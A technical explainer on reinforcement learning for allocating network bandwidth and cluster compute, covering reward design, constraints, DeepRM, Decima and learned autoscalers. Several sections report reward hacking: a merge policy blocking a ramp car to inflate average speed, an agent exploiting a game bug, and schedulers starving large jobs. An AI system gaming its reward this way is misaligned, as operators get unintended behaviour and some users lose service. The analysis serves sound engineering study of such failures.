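# Reinforcement learning for allocating bandwidth and compute: reported results and the difficulty of specifying the reward

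## How reinforcement learning is set up for an allocation problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score after each one. For more than a decade, researchers have applied it to sharing limited capacity in computer networks and data centres. The capacity may be the bits per second that a link can carry, processor time, server memory, or a band of radio spectrum shared by many phones. Demand changes from one second to the next, and capacity given to one user is unavailable to the others.

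Most of these decisions still come from rules that engineers write and tune by hand. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes the practice in large data centres. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services across many servers, by default adds or removes copies of a service by comparing one measure of how busy it is with a threshold. Google's Borg system packs jobs onto machines by priority. Other engineers use control theory, where a controller measures the gap between a target and the current value and corrects for it, or optimisation solvers, which search a mathematical model of the system for the best allocation that stays within every stated limit. Optimisation has been the main method for wireless allocation for decades, according to *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep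 reinforcement learning* (2026). But it needs an accurate model, and in a mobile network engineers must revisit the model whenever traffic, topology or objectives change, according to *Hybrid AI for AI-Native RAN Control* (2026).

Learning offered a way to avoid analytic models of network behaviour, which Wang, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning for Networking*, argued are hard to build. They also argued that researchers often had to solve each network scenario separately, where one training method might serve for many. Khilji and colleagues write that a threshold rule reacts only to current conditions and cannot express coupled choices, such as which job should go on which machine. A learned rule could express such choices and act before demand arrives. In service orchestration, the field they survey, learning has so far had no noticeable impact in production.

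### The parts of the problem

For example, a video stream and a file backup might share a small office's internet connection, whose capacity varies between 3 and 6 megabits per second (Mbps). Every two seconds, a controller sets the video's sending rate, and the backup gets the remaining capacity. If the video rate exceeds the connection's capacity, the viewer's player uses up its buffer (the few seconds of video it holds in reserve) and the picture stalls.

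The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process. The state is the information used to make each decision, which in the office example is the recent capacity of the connection, the seconds of video in the buffer and the last rate chosen. An action is one allocation, such as 4 Mbps for the next two seconds. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In the office, it covers both changes in the connection's capacity and the filling or draining of the buffer. "Markov" means that earlier history adds nothing to a prediction made from the present state. Real networks satisfy this only roughly, since the controller rarely sees everyone else's traffic.

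After each action the learner receives the reward, a single number. The policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action, and in the work on networks it is usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count, so changing it can change which behaviour is best even when the reward stays the same. Suppose that sending at 5 Mbps earns rewards of 5, 5 and then −3 when the buffer empties, while sending at 3 Mbps earns 3 at every step. Over these three steps, sending at 3 Mbps has the higher discounted total when γ = 0.9 (8.13 to 7.07), but sending at 5 Mbps does when γ = 0.5 (6.75 to 5.25).

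Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The learner runs it for a stretch called an episode, and an algorithm then adjusts the neural network so that actions with high returns become more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. Training on a live connection would expose real viewers to the early mistakes, so researchers generally use a simulator. Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained for 100,000 steps of two seconds each, or about 55 hours of simulated traffic. However, Khilji and colleagues observe that no simulator fully reproduces the queueing, the contention and the behaviour of other tenants that determine an action's effect in a real system.

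### Several aims in one number

The office wants a sharp picture and few stalls. Reinforcement learning in its standard form accepts one number, so the designer has to combine the two, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

reward = bitrate − w × percentage of time stalled

Suppose training can produce two policies. Policy A delivers 4 Mbps on average and stalls 2% of the time. Policy B delivers 3 Mbps and stalls 0.5% of the time. If the score is average Mbps minus w times the stall percentage, A scores 4 − 2w and B scores 3 − 0.5w, and the two are equal at w ≈ 0.67.

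| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.75 | A |
| 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | tie |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | B |
| 2 | 0.00 | 2.00 | B |

The connection and the viewers are the same in every row, so the weight alone determines which policy scores highest. Setting it requires an operator to say how many Mbps one percentage point of stalling is worth, which is an odd quantity to ask for. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that the main risks of reinforcement learning arise at this stage, when the task is first specified, and recommend that designers document why they chose their reward.

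An engineer balancing two aims can find a workable weight by trial, but the search quickly gets harder as aims are added. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal under up to three side requirements: keep a marker in view 90% of the time, stay off forbidden ground 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and still did the main task well. None of the 343 combinations did so for three requirements. A finer grid might have included a few that worked, but testing each combination requires a full training run.

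### Limits and prices

Often the operator never wanted a trade in the first place. A service-level objective (SLO) is a stated target, such as 99% of requests answered within 200 milliseconds, and the natural way to write it down is as a constraint. Let R be the expected reward of a policy, C its expected cost (here the percentage of time stalled) and d the limit. The constrained problem is

maximise R subject to C ≤ d

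With d = 1%, policy A is out, whatever its bitrate. To solve such problems with ordinary learning algorithms, researchers commonly move the limit into the objective, a step called Lagrangian relaxation, and maximise

R − λ(C − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is zero or more. If the designer picks λ once and leaves it, something goes wrong that the formula half hides. Multiply it out and it reads R − λC + λd. The last term is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which one wins. The limit d has dropped out of the choice, and what remains is the weighted sum from before with λ in place of w.

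A fixed λ therefore sets how much extra throughput makes up for each unit of violation. At λ = 1, policy B beats A, and the office's 1% limit appears to be enforced. Now suppose the office buys a faster connection, on which a new policy delivers 6 Mbps with 3% stalls. Leaving out the constant, that policy scores 3 against B's 2.5, so training will prefer it even though it stalls three times as much as the limit allows. Khilji and colleagues call it a "category error" to encode an SLO as one term of a reward. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) add in *Position* that this also weakens accountability, because lowering a coefficient has the same effect as raising a stated limit but is less visible and can pass for routine tuning.

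The alternative is to adjust λ during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy and updating λ, which tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit and fall when it does not. In the office example, suppose that λ starts at zero, each update adds 0.1 × (C − d) to it, and training always finds the better of the two policies. A is better at first, so λ rises by 0.1 per update until it reaches 0.7. B is then better, and because its stalls are half a point under the limit, λ falls to 0.65. From then on, training repeats a cycle of A once and B twice. Over each cycle, stalls average exactly 1% and the bitrate averages 3.33 Mbps, which is higher than with B alone.

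No fixed weight would have singled out that mixture. Training picks A when the weight is below 0.67 and B when it is above, and at 0.67 every mixture of the two scores the same. Roy and colleagues note more generally that the best policy under constraints may have to be random. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a problem in which no linear combination of rewards can induce the best policy. Adapting λ during training does not solve this either, because an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment is left with A or B. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make λ part of the state and keep updating it while the policy runs.

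Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared the adaptive version with fixed values of λ on six simulated robots, with average motor torque limited to 25%. With λ fixed at 0.1, the swimming robot averaged 32.8%, well over the limit. The "half-cheetah" averaged only 13.9%, but its reward was −0.4, compared with 2,989.5 when there was no penalty. With the adaptive method, the swimming robot averaged 24% and earned a reward of 72.7, while the half-cheetah averaged 26.7% and earned 1,547.1. The adaptive method left three of the six robots slightly above the limit. For the two-legged walker, the run without any penalty already met the limit and earned more than five times the reward of the adaptive run.

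Ramirez and colleagues found a similar advantage outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, met the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the adaptive multiplier did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked, that adaptive multipliers can oscillate, and that a limit met in training may fail on new data. They also accept that a penalty is better when the limit is only a preference. The operator should therefore decide whether avoiding stalls in the office is a preference or a requirement before a formula is chosen.

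### Five ways to miss the operator's intention

A reward can depart from what the operator wants in at least five ways.

- A poor proxy: the reward uses a measurable quantity in place of the one that matters, such as bitrate for picture quality.
- Wrong weights: the reward has the right quantities at the wrong rate of exchange, so that A wins where the operator would have picked B.
- A limit treated as a price: the policy breaks the limit whenever the gain elsewhere is large enough.
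- Uncounted harm to others: the office backup never finishes, because no term in the reward refers to it. On a public link the loser may be another sender.
- Exploitable flaws in the simulator or scorer: if the scorer counts stalls only after playback has begun, a video that never starts has a perfect record.

Flaws of this sort open the way to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward by behaviour the designer did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the phenomenon: optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the pair ranks in opposite orders. Writing J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under the two rewards, the condition is that some π and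 π′ exist with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In the office example, if the proxy reward is bitrate alone and the true reward is bitrate minus the stall percentage, A scores higher than B on the proxy (4 to 3) but lower on the true reward (2 to 2.5), so the two reward functions are a hackable pair.

The condition is easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the learner may use any policy, including random ones, any two rewards meet it unless one of them is constant. Hackability is therefore a poor guide to actual danger, because the definition requires only that a bad exchange exists, not that training would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimised policy earns less true reward than some base policy. For an allocation problem, the obvious base is the baseline controller, the non-learned method already in use. If the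 office now runs B and training on bitrate produces A, that is reward hacking. If its present rule instead gives 2 Mbps with 0.5% stalls, for a true reward of 1.5, then A is an improvement and not reward hacking, even though B would have been better.

Either test needs the true reward, which operators seldom have in writing. As a practical substitute, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real measures of the task separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a network controller raises throughput by violating latency constraints, and the reward curve would show this failure as progress.

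*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides the best systematic evidence on how often flawed rewards do damage. Of the nine flawed rewards it tests across four simulated tasks, five led to policies with low true reward. These five included one of the four rewards with wrong weights and three of the four that used the wrong quantity. The numbers are small, and longer training on one of the apparently harmless weightings also lowered the true reward, but the results suggest that choosing what to measure deserves more care, relative to tuning coefficients, than it gets. Most of the flawed rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but this did not prevent the failures.

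One of their tasks is itself an allocation problem. Cars on a ramp need to merge onto a busy highway, and the learned policy controls some of them. The goal is to keep average commute time low, but the proxy reward is average speed. Policies with small neural networks let the car on the ramp merge, while larger ones stopped it there permanently, which meant the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised average speed but also increased average commute time. A network controller rewarded for average throughput could similarly stall a minority of flows.

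Pan and colleagues also came across the last item on the list by accident. In an aeroplane game that rewarded survival without shooting, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such anecdotes from across machine learning, separates cases where a system games the training signal from those where it breaks the intended constraints of its environment. The two need different remedies, because changing the reward won't stop an agent from exploiting a simulator bug if the bug still earns reward.

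### Delay as a proxy for congestion

The load-balancing study by Singh and colleagues shows that a poor proxy can look reasonable beforehand. They simulated an organisation with two outgoing links, a private carrier link of 6 Mbps and an internet link of 15 Mbps. Traffic from other users took up 5 to 8 Mbps of the internet link, and the controller could detect it only through its effects on delay and loss. Every two seconds, the controller chose what share of the traffic flows to send over each link. Total demand varied between about 0.3 and 1.3 times the combined capacity.

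Singh and colleagues found that penalizing delay alone was not sufficient, although delay seems a natural choice because packets wait longer as a link fills. A router holds waiting packets in a buffer of fixed size, here 100 packets. If each packet carries 1,500 bytes, a common maximum, a full buffer takes 0.2 seconds to drain at 6 Mbps. Delay climbs towards that figure as congestion builds, then stops rising because the router drops any packets that arrive when the buffer is full. A link slightly over capacity and a link far over capacity can therefore show the same delay and differ only in how many packets they lose, so a policy trained on delay alone gains nothing by relieving the worse one.

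Plain throughput also failed as a reward, because low throughput may only mean that nobody wanted to send much. The researchers, who call reward design the "most tricky" part of their work, settled on two rewards, one based on packet loss and one on the share of each flow's demand that the network satisfied. The second is meant to ignore any extra data that arrives late, so it should cap each flow's satisfaction at 1. But the printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the satisfied share, when it should take the smaller. That formula could not produce the negative rewards the paper reports, so the error is probably in the paper and not in the code. If the code had contained the same error, the policy would have trained on a reward that ignored shortfalls and increased with late data.

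With the loss-based reward, the learned policy did better than the baseline controller, which placed flows in proportion to link capacity and could not respond to the background traffic. The best policies avoided packet loss entirely in around 30% of steps, against 22% for the baseline. These results come from simulation, and the baseline was fairly simple. The new reward was also incomplete. Delay improved in 80 to 90% of cases but got slightly worse in the rest, because the policy relied on the private link, where a full buffer takes longer to drain. Singh and colleagues removed that effect by resizing the buffer, without changing the reward.

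## Scheduling jobs in a compute cluster

A compute cluster is a group of servers that many users share. Users submit jobs, such as a database query or a nightly sales report, and a scheduler decides which waiting job runs next and how much processor time and memory it gets. Common hand-written rules include "first in, first out", which runs jobs in order of arrival; "shortest job first", which runs the quickest waiting job; and fair sharing, which gives every job an equal part of the cluster.

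Two systems developed under Hongzi Mao at MIT made reinforcement learning a serious option for cluster scheduling. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presented DeepRM and tested it on a simulated cluster. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) presented Decima, which ran on real servers and appeared at the SIGCOMM networking conference in 2019. Later researchers still build on both systems and compare their own work against them.

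### DeepRM

DeepRM's policy receives a grid for each resource (processor and memory) showing how much of it the running jobs will occupy over the next 20 time steps. It also receives the length and resource needs of the first ten waiting jobs, and a count of the jobs behind them. Each action picks one of the ten jobs to start, or none, and the simulator stops the clock so that the policy can start several jobs in the same time step. Time moves on when the policy picks "none" or a job that does not fit. This design needs only 11 possible actions, whereas choosing any subset of the ten jobs at once would need 1,024.

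In the simulated workload, 80% of jobs lasted 1 to 3 steps and the rest lasted 10 to 15. The long jobs accounted for about 60% of the total running time. Mao and colleagues trained the policy on 100 arrival sequences, running each sequence 20 times per round. A thousand rounds at 80 seconds each took about 22 hours on one 24-core server.

The main objective was to minimise average slowdown. A job's slowdown is its completion time, measured from arrival, divided by its running time, so a job that starts at once has a slowdown of 1. A second version was trained to minimise average completion time. The baselines were shortest job first; a packing rule that picks the job whose needs best match the free resources; and Tetris*, which combines the two. The results below are for demand at 130% of capacity.

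| Scheduler | Average slowdown | Average completion time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, trained on slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM, trained on completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Tetris* | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |
| Packing rule | 12.46 | 27.98 |

Each version of DeepRM did best on the measure it was trained for. But the version trained on slowdown beat Tetris* by 39% on that measure and had an average completion time 8% longer. An operator who cared about completion time and chose slowdown as a reasonable proxy would have had shorter completion times with Tetris*, the hand-written rule.

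The simulation was also simple. The cluster was one pool of resources with no boundaries between machines, the scheduler had each job's running time on arrival, and jobs could not be interrupted.

### Decima

Decima schedules jobs for Apache Spark, a system for processing large data sets. A Spark job consists of stages, some of which cannot start until others finish, and each stage consists of tasks that can run in parallel on workers called executors. Decima decides which stage to run next and how many executors each job may use. Extra executors help some jobs much more than others. On 100 GB of data, one benchmark query runs faster with up to 40 parallel tasks, while another stops improving at 20.

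For every stage, the policy receives the number of tasks left, their average duration, the number of executors already working on the stage, the number of free executors, and whether the free ones already belong to the same job. A graph neural network passes this information along the links between stages and produces summaries of each stage, each job and the whole cluster. Each action selects one stage and caps the number of executors for that stage's job. Spark calls the policy repeatedly until no free executors or no runnable stages remain. The network has only 12,736 parameters and takes less than 15 milliseconds on average to produce a decision.

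Mao and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator, which predicted real job durations to within 5% on average when a job ran alone and 9% when jobs shared the cluster. They then tested the policy on 25 real worker machines running queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. The strongest hand-written rule on this testbed gave each job a share of the executors proportional to Tᵅ, where T is the job's total work. For each experiment, they tried 41 values of α and kept the best.

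Over 100 batches of 20 jobs that arrived together, Decima's average completion time was 21% lower than this tuned rule's. When 1,000 jobs arrived one after another and kept the cluster about 85% busy, the tuned rule was the only baseline that could keep up with them, and Decima's average completion time was 29% lower than the rule's. The paper's larger gains, of 32% and 43%, come from simulations in which jobs also needed different amounts of memory.

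The 21% and 29% were measured on real machines, but in a testbed running benchmark queries rather than a production cluster. They also depend on training the policy on a workload like the one it will schedule. In a test where a job arrived every 45 seconds on average, a policy trained at that rate averaged 65.4 seconds per job, compared with 91.2 for the tuned rule. A policy trained on one arrival every 75 seconds averaged 104.8, worse than the rule. In a 2026 re-test, Khilji and colleagues reproduced DeepRM's basic result but could not reconstruct Decima's 21% from the released code.

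### What the two rewards add up to

At every time step, DeepRM's reward is the sum of −1/T over all unfinished jobs, where T is each job's running time. A job that spends C steps in the system, waiting or running, therefore adds −C/T to the total reward, which is the negative of its slowdown. If the discount factor is 1, the total reward over an episode is the negative of the sum of all slowdowns.

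Decima makes decisions at irregular moments, whenever a job arrives or a stage finishes, so its reward has to include the time that has passed:

rₖ = −(tₖ − tₖ₋₁) × Jₖ

Here tₖ is the time of the k-th action and Jₖ is the number of jobs in the system since the previous action. Each job present during an interval adds the interval's length to the penalty, so by the time it finishes, it has added its completion time. The total reward is therefore the negative of the sum of completion times.

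Suppose jobs A, B and C, which need 1, 2 and 10 steps, arrive together at a cluster that can run one job at a time. If they run from shortest to longest, they finish at steps 1, 3 and 13.

| Steps | Jobs present | DeepRM reward | Decima reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | −(1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = −1.6 | −1 × 3 = −3 |
| 2–3 | B, C | −2 × (0.5 + 0.1) = −1.2 | −2 × 2 = −4 |
| 4–13 | C | −10 × 0.1 = −1.0 | −10 × 1 = −10 |
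| Total | | −3.8 | −17 |

The slowdowns are 1, 1.5 and 1.3, which sum to 3.8, and the completion times sum to 17, so the totals are −3.8 and −17. If the longest job goes first, they fall to −20 and −35.

In an endless stream of jobs, the sum of completion times grows without limit. Mao and colleagues therefore train Decima to minimise the average penalty per unit of time, which is the average number of jobs in the system. This number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average completion time, a basic result about queues known as Little's law. If a job arrives every 45 seconds and two jobs are present on average, the average completion time is 90 seconds. The scheduler can't control arrivals, so it can reduce the number of jobs present only by finishing them sooner.

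Both rewards accurately measure their stated objectives, unlike many rewards in this field. Where they differ from what the operator intended, the problem is in the objective itself.

### What an average leaves out

Delaying one 10-step job by 5 steps adds 5/10 = 0.5 to the sum of slowdowns, while delaying five 1-step jobs by 1 step each adds 5. The total delay is 5 steps in both cases, but DeepRM's reward penalizes the second ten times as heavily.

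Decima's reward applies the same penalty, 5, for delaying one job by five steps as for delaying five jobs by one step each. It still favours running short jobs first, because a long job at the front of the queue delays every job behind it. Running a 10-step job before five 1-step jobs delays each of the five by 10 steps, for a total penalty of 50, while running the short jobs first delays only the long job, by 5 steps, for a penalty of 5.

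Hand-written rules also favor small jobs once engineers tune them for average completion time. In the rule compared with Decima, the best α was usually around −1. An α of −1 makes each job's share inversely proportional to its size, so jobs A, B and C would get 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%.

Mao and colleagues found that, with demand at 110% of capacity, DeepRM left capacity idle in 23.4% of time steps by holding back jobs that would have fitted. More than 99% of these jobs needed 10 steps or longer. DeepRM could not interrupt running jobs, so keeping some room free let small jobs start as soon as they arrived. Small jobs had much lower slowdowns than under Tetris*, and large jobs had higher ones. The researchers consider this the best strategy for average slowdown in a heavily loaded cluster where small jobs outnumber large ones by four to one.

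An operator might well accept delaying large jobs to run small ones first if the small jobs are queries from people waiting at a screen and the large ones are overnight reports with hours to spare. The delay becomes starvation when small jobs keep arriving and the large job never runs. An operator would object to a much shorter delay if the large job had a deadline, or if the same department always owned the large jobs.

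DeepRM's experiments could not show whether it would starve some jobs indefinitely, because each training episode had a fixed number of arriving jobs and continued until all of them had finished. Holding back large jobs carries little penalty when a quiet period always follows, which may partly explain why DeepRM does it. Mao and colleagues list the short time horizon as a limitation.

A scheduler that clears the queue more efficiently can reduce the average completion time without delaying large jobs. In a simulation based on about 20,000 jobs from a production cluster at Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, Decima finished jobs of every size faster than the best competing scheduler, although small jobs gained most. The average can also improve when small jobs finish sooner but large ones wait longer, so an operator needs the results broken down by job size, along with the longest wait.

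### Starvation caused by the end of an episode

Decima starved large jobs under two training arrangements, even though its reward was the same. In one, every episode ended at a fixed time. The learner received no penalty for jobs left unfinished at that point, so the best strategy was to run short jobs and put off certain large ones until the end. In the three-job example, an episode that always ended after step 3 would lose the last row of the table, and job C would add the same penalty whether it was about to run or would never run. Mao and colleagues found that policies trained this way starved some jobs indefinitely when used on a continuous stream of jobs.

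To fix this, they ended each episode at a random time drawn from an exponential distribution. The expected time remaining is then the same however long the episode has lasted, so the policy cannot predict the end and delay jobs until then.

The other arrangement trained the policy only on batches of jobs that arrived together. Running the large jobs last can lower a batch's average completion time, and the large jobs still run once the smaller ones finish. When new jobs kept arriving, however, the policy kept delaying the large ones. On a cluster more than 65% busy, its average completion time was worse than the tuned rule's, even though it was trained to minimise that measure.

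These cases belong with the simulator flaws in the earlier list of ways to miss the operator's intention, because an engineer who checked only the reward formula would have found nothing to correct.

### Repairs and what they cost

Mao and colleagues suggest several ways to change Decima's objective, but do not test them. One is to add a large penalty for every missed deadline. The scheduler can still miss a deadline if doing so improves its total reward. Once a job is late, this penalty does not grow, so only the ordinary penalty for delay discourages making the job much later. The operator also has to get deadlines from users, who have a reason to ask for earlier ones than they need.

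A reward based on the 90th percentile of job durations would emphasize slow jobs but ignore how long the slowest tenth take. In DeepRM's workload, where a fifth of the jobs are large, half of the large jobs could wait forever without changing the 90th percentile. Such a reward also gives the learner less information, since in a batch of 100 jobs a single job may determine the percentile, while all 100 affect the average.

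Fairness is the only fix whose effect on average completion time we can estimate from the Decima experiments. Setting α to zero in the hand-written rule gives every job an equal share, and the tuned version improved on that average by 11%. Insisting on equal shares would therefore forgo roughly that improvement on this workload, plus any further gain from learning. A weaker guarantee, such as at least half of an equal share for every job, should increase the average less. Mao and colleagues leave minimising the average under a strict fairness guarantee to future research.

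Engineers can also enforce the limit outside the reward, by making the scheduler start any job that has waited longer than a set time. Decima already prevents its policy from choosing stages that are not ready to run, and a maximum wait could restrict its choices in the same way, so that the policy could not exceed the limit to earn more reward. However, if demand stays above capacity, more and more jobs will reach the limit, and no scheduler can start them all on time.

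### Random arrivals and a noisy reward

A scheduler's reward depends on the jobs that arrive after a decision as well as on the decision itself, so a good decision made just before a rush of large jobs can earn a very low reward. Both DeepRM and Decima learn with REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely if its return exceeds a reference value and less likely if it falls short. This value is usually called a "baseline", but it is unrelated to the baseline controllers. If it is the average return over all episodes, random variation in arrivals can hide the effect of the decision.

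Suppose that a good decision returns −20 and a bad one −25, and that a burst of jobs arriving afterwards lowers either return by 180. The good decision is better by 5 whether or not the burst arrives. If all four combinations of decision and burst are equally likely, the average return is −112.5.

| Arrivals | Decision | Return | Minus overall average | Minus average for the same arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
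| Quiet | Good | −20 | +92.5 | +2.5 |
| Quiet | Bad | −25 | +87.5 | −2.5 |
| Burst | Good | −200 | −87.5 | +2.5 |
| Burst | Bad | −205 | −92.5 | −2.5 |

When the learner compares each run with the overall average, it makes the bad decision more likely after a quiet spell and the good one less likely after a burst. These errors cancel out in the long run, but the learner needs many episodes to detect a difference of 5 among swings of 180. If it compares only runs with the same job arrivals, every run moves it toward the good decision.

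Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, call this an input-dependent baseline and prove that it does not bias the training. For a given state and arrival sequence, the reference value b is the same whichever action the policy picks. Its expected effect on the update is therefore

b × Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = b × ∇Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

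where the sum runs over all actions a, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1.

The proof requires job arrivals to be independent of the scheduler's actions. A simulator that replays a recorded sequence meets this requirement. On a real cluster, users may submit less work when the queue is long, in which case arrivals depend partly on the scheduler's actions. The method also uses arrivals that come after the decision, which is possible in training because the policy never receives them.

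Mao and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where a policy sent each new job to one of two equally fast servers. The best policy is known to be choosing the shorter queue, but a standard learning algorithm struggled to find it. The input-dependent baseline reduced the variance of the training updates by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in testing by 33%.

DeepRM averaged over runs of the same job sequence in 2016. For Decima, where sequences vary more, fixing the sequence across a group of episodes halved the average completion time on clusters more than 75% busy. This technique doesn't change the objective, so the policy gets better at lowering average completion time regardless of which jobs have to wait.

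### After Decima

Later researchers have applied the approach to supercomputers (*RLScheduler* and *Decentralized Distributed Proximal Policy Optimization (DD-PPO) for High Performance Computing Scheduling*, 2025) and to Kubernetes. *A Kubernetes custom scheduler based on reinforcement learning for compute-intensive pods* (2026) claims to cut processor use by more than 20% by concentrating work on fewer servers. This saves much energy only if the operator switches off the idle servers. Other researchers have used language models to write the scheduling code.

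A more cautious design leaves the existing scheduler in place. Kubernetes first filters out servers that cannot run a job, then ranks the rest by adding up several scores, such as how full each server is. In *Learning to Score*, Asenov, Deng and colleagues at Huawei (2026) train a policy only to set the weights of these scores, partly because of concerns about the safety of a learned scheduler in production. Hard limits stay in the filters, so the policy cannot break them to earn more reward. The reward is the best improvement over the default weights among all the settings tried in an episode, so poor settings along the way are not penalized. This is sensible in a simulator but would not be on a live cluster, where every trial affects real jobs. In simulation, the method did 33% better than fixed weights and 12% better than the best alternative tuning method.

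None of the work discussed here documents a cluster scheduler trained by reinforcement learning and running in production in 2025 or 2026, though a company could be using one without having published it. Khilji and colleagues, writing in June 2026, still list resource allocation as having evidence only from simulation. In *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) review scheduling more widely, including in factories and other industries, and their revised version covers literature up to August 2026. They found machine learning in operating use, but no common basis for judging its long-term performance. They also point out that a system can be in use without releasing its schedules automatically.

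## Adding and removing containers as demand changes

A cluster scheduler divides a fixed set of servers among waiting jobs, while an autoscaler decides how much capacity a continuously running service, such as an online shop, should have as its traffic changes. The service usually runs as several identical containers, each a packaged copy of the program with its own allotment of processor time and memory. Horizontal scaling adds or removes containers, and vertical scaling changes the allotment of each one. Cloud vendors mostly prefer horizontal scaling, according to *OptScaler* (2023), because it is easy to implement and makes a service more fault-tolerant. Having too few containers makes requests queue and the service miss its SLO, while having too many leaves the operator paying for idle processors.

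### The Kubernetes rule

The horizontal autoscaler in Kubernetes checks a service every 15 seconds and calculates

desired containers = current containers × (measured utilisation ÷ target utilisation)

rounded up. If the target is 50%, four containers running at 75% become six. Two further settings keep the rule steady. It ignores any difference of less than 10% from the target, so four containers at 54% stay at four. It also adds containers at once but waits before removing them, using the highest number it has recommended in the past 300 seconds. If utilisation of the six containers drops to 25% for a minute, the formula asks for three, but the service keeps six.

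*Mitigating Temporal Blindness in Kubernetes Autoscaling* (Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, 2026) attributes missed SLOs during traffic spikes to the autoscaling rule's late reactions. It also reports "flapping", where the number of containers repeatedly rises and falls as traffic subsides.

### A learned autoscaler and its prices

Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini presented the best-known learned autoscaler in *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (2019). It uses one policy to control both the number of containers and the resources each one gets. They tested it in simulation and in a prototype built on Docker Swarm, another tool for running containers.

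Rossi (2018), in *Autonomic Container Elasticity through Reinforcement Learning*, described an earlier version of the design. The state consists of the number of containers (up to ten), their processor utilisation to the nearest 10%, and the share of a processor that each one has. In the simpler version, the policy has five actions: add a container, remove one, raise the share, lower it, or do nothing. A nine-action version can change the number and the share together. There are only about 1,100 states, so the policy needs no neural network. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for the expected long-term cost of taking action a in state s. After each step, the basic method (Q-learning) updates the entry it has just used:

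Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [c + γ min Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is the cost just incurred, s′ is the next state, the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and η sets how much each experience changes the estimate. A model-based version also estimates how likely each next state is, which helps it learn from fewer steps.

The learner minimises a cost, which is the same as maximising a reward with the opposite sign. The 2019 version used

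cost = 0.90 × SLO violation + 0.09 × resources + 0.01 × reconfiguration

The first term is a penalty for exceeding the target response time. The second grows with the number and size of the containers. The third accounts for the interruption to the service when a container is resized.

Suppose that each term runs from 0 to 1 and that every change counts as one reconfiguration. With these weights, one full-size container out of ten adds a penalty of 0.009 per step, so removing it for a step is worthwhile if this raises the chance of a violation by less than one percentage point (0.009 ÷ 0.90). Removing it and later putting it back adds a reconfiguration penalty of 0.02. Three steps without it avoid a penalty of 0.027, so removing a container lowers the total penalty even if it is needed again three steps later.

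In Rossi's 2018 simulations, where reconfiguration had an even smaller weight of 0.001, the policies changed the allocation often. Q-learning reconfigured the service in 77 to 90% of steps and violated the target in 19 to 28%. The model-based version violated the target in only 1.2 to 1.6% of steps but still reconfigured the service in 34 to 47%.

### The 2026 re-test

Khilji and colleagues re-tested this autoscaler alongside DeepRM and Decima, the two schedulers from the previous section, to find out whether learned policies fail under conditions that are common in production. They pre-registered nine predictions, recording them in a timestamped document before running the tests. Each prediction was that, under one of three disturbances, a learned policy would do worse than the hand-written rule supplied with its code.

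One disturbance was lag, where the controllers acted on old measurements (ten seconds old in Rossi's case). Another was a heavier-tailed workload, which contains occasional very large pieces of work. The last was a small change to the learned policy's input, calculated to mislead it, while the hand-written rule still received accurate data. For each prediction, the researchers ran both controllers on the same 30 random seeds or stretches of traffic ("windows"). In the table, a positive number means the learned policy did better.

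| System and measure | Undisturbed | Lag | Heavier tail | Misleading input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, average slowdown | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi, total cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
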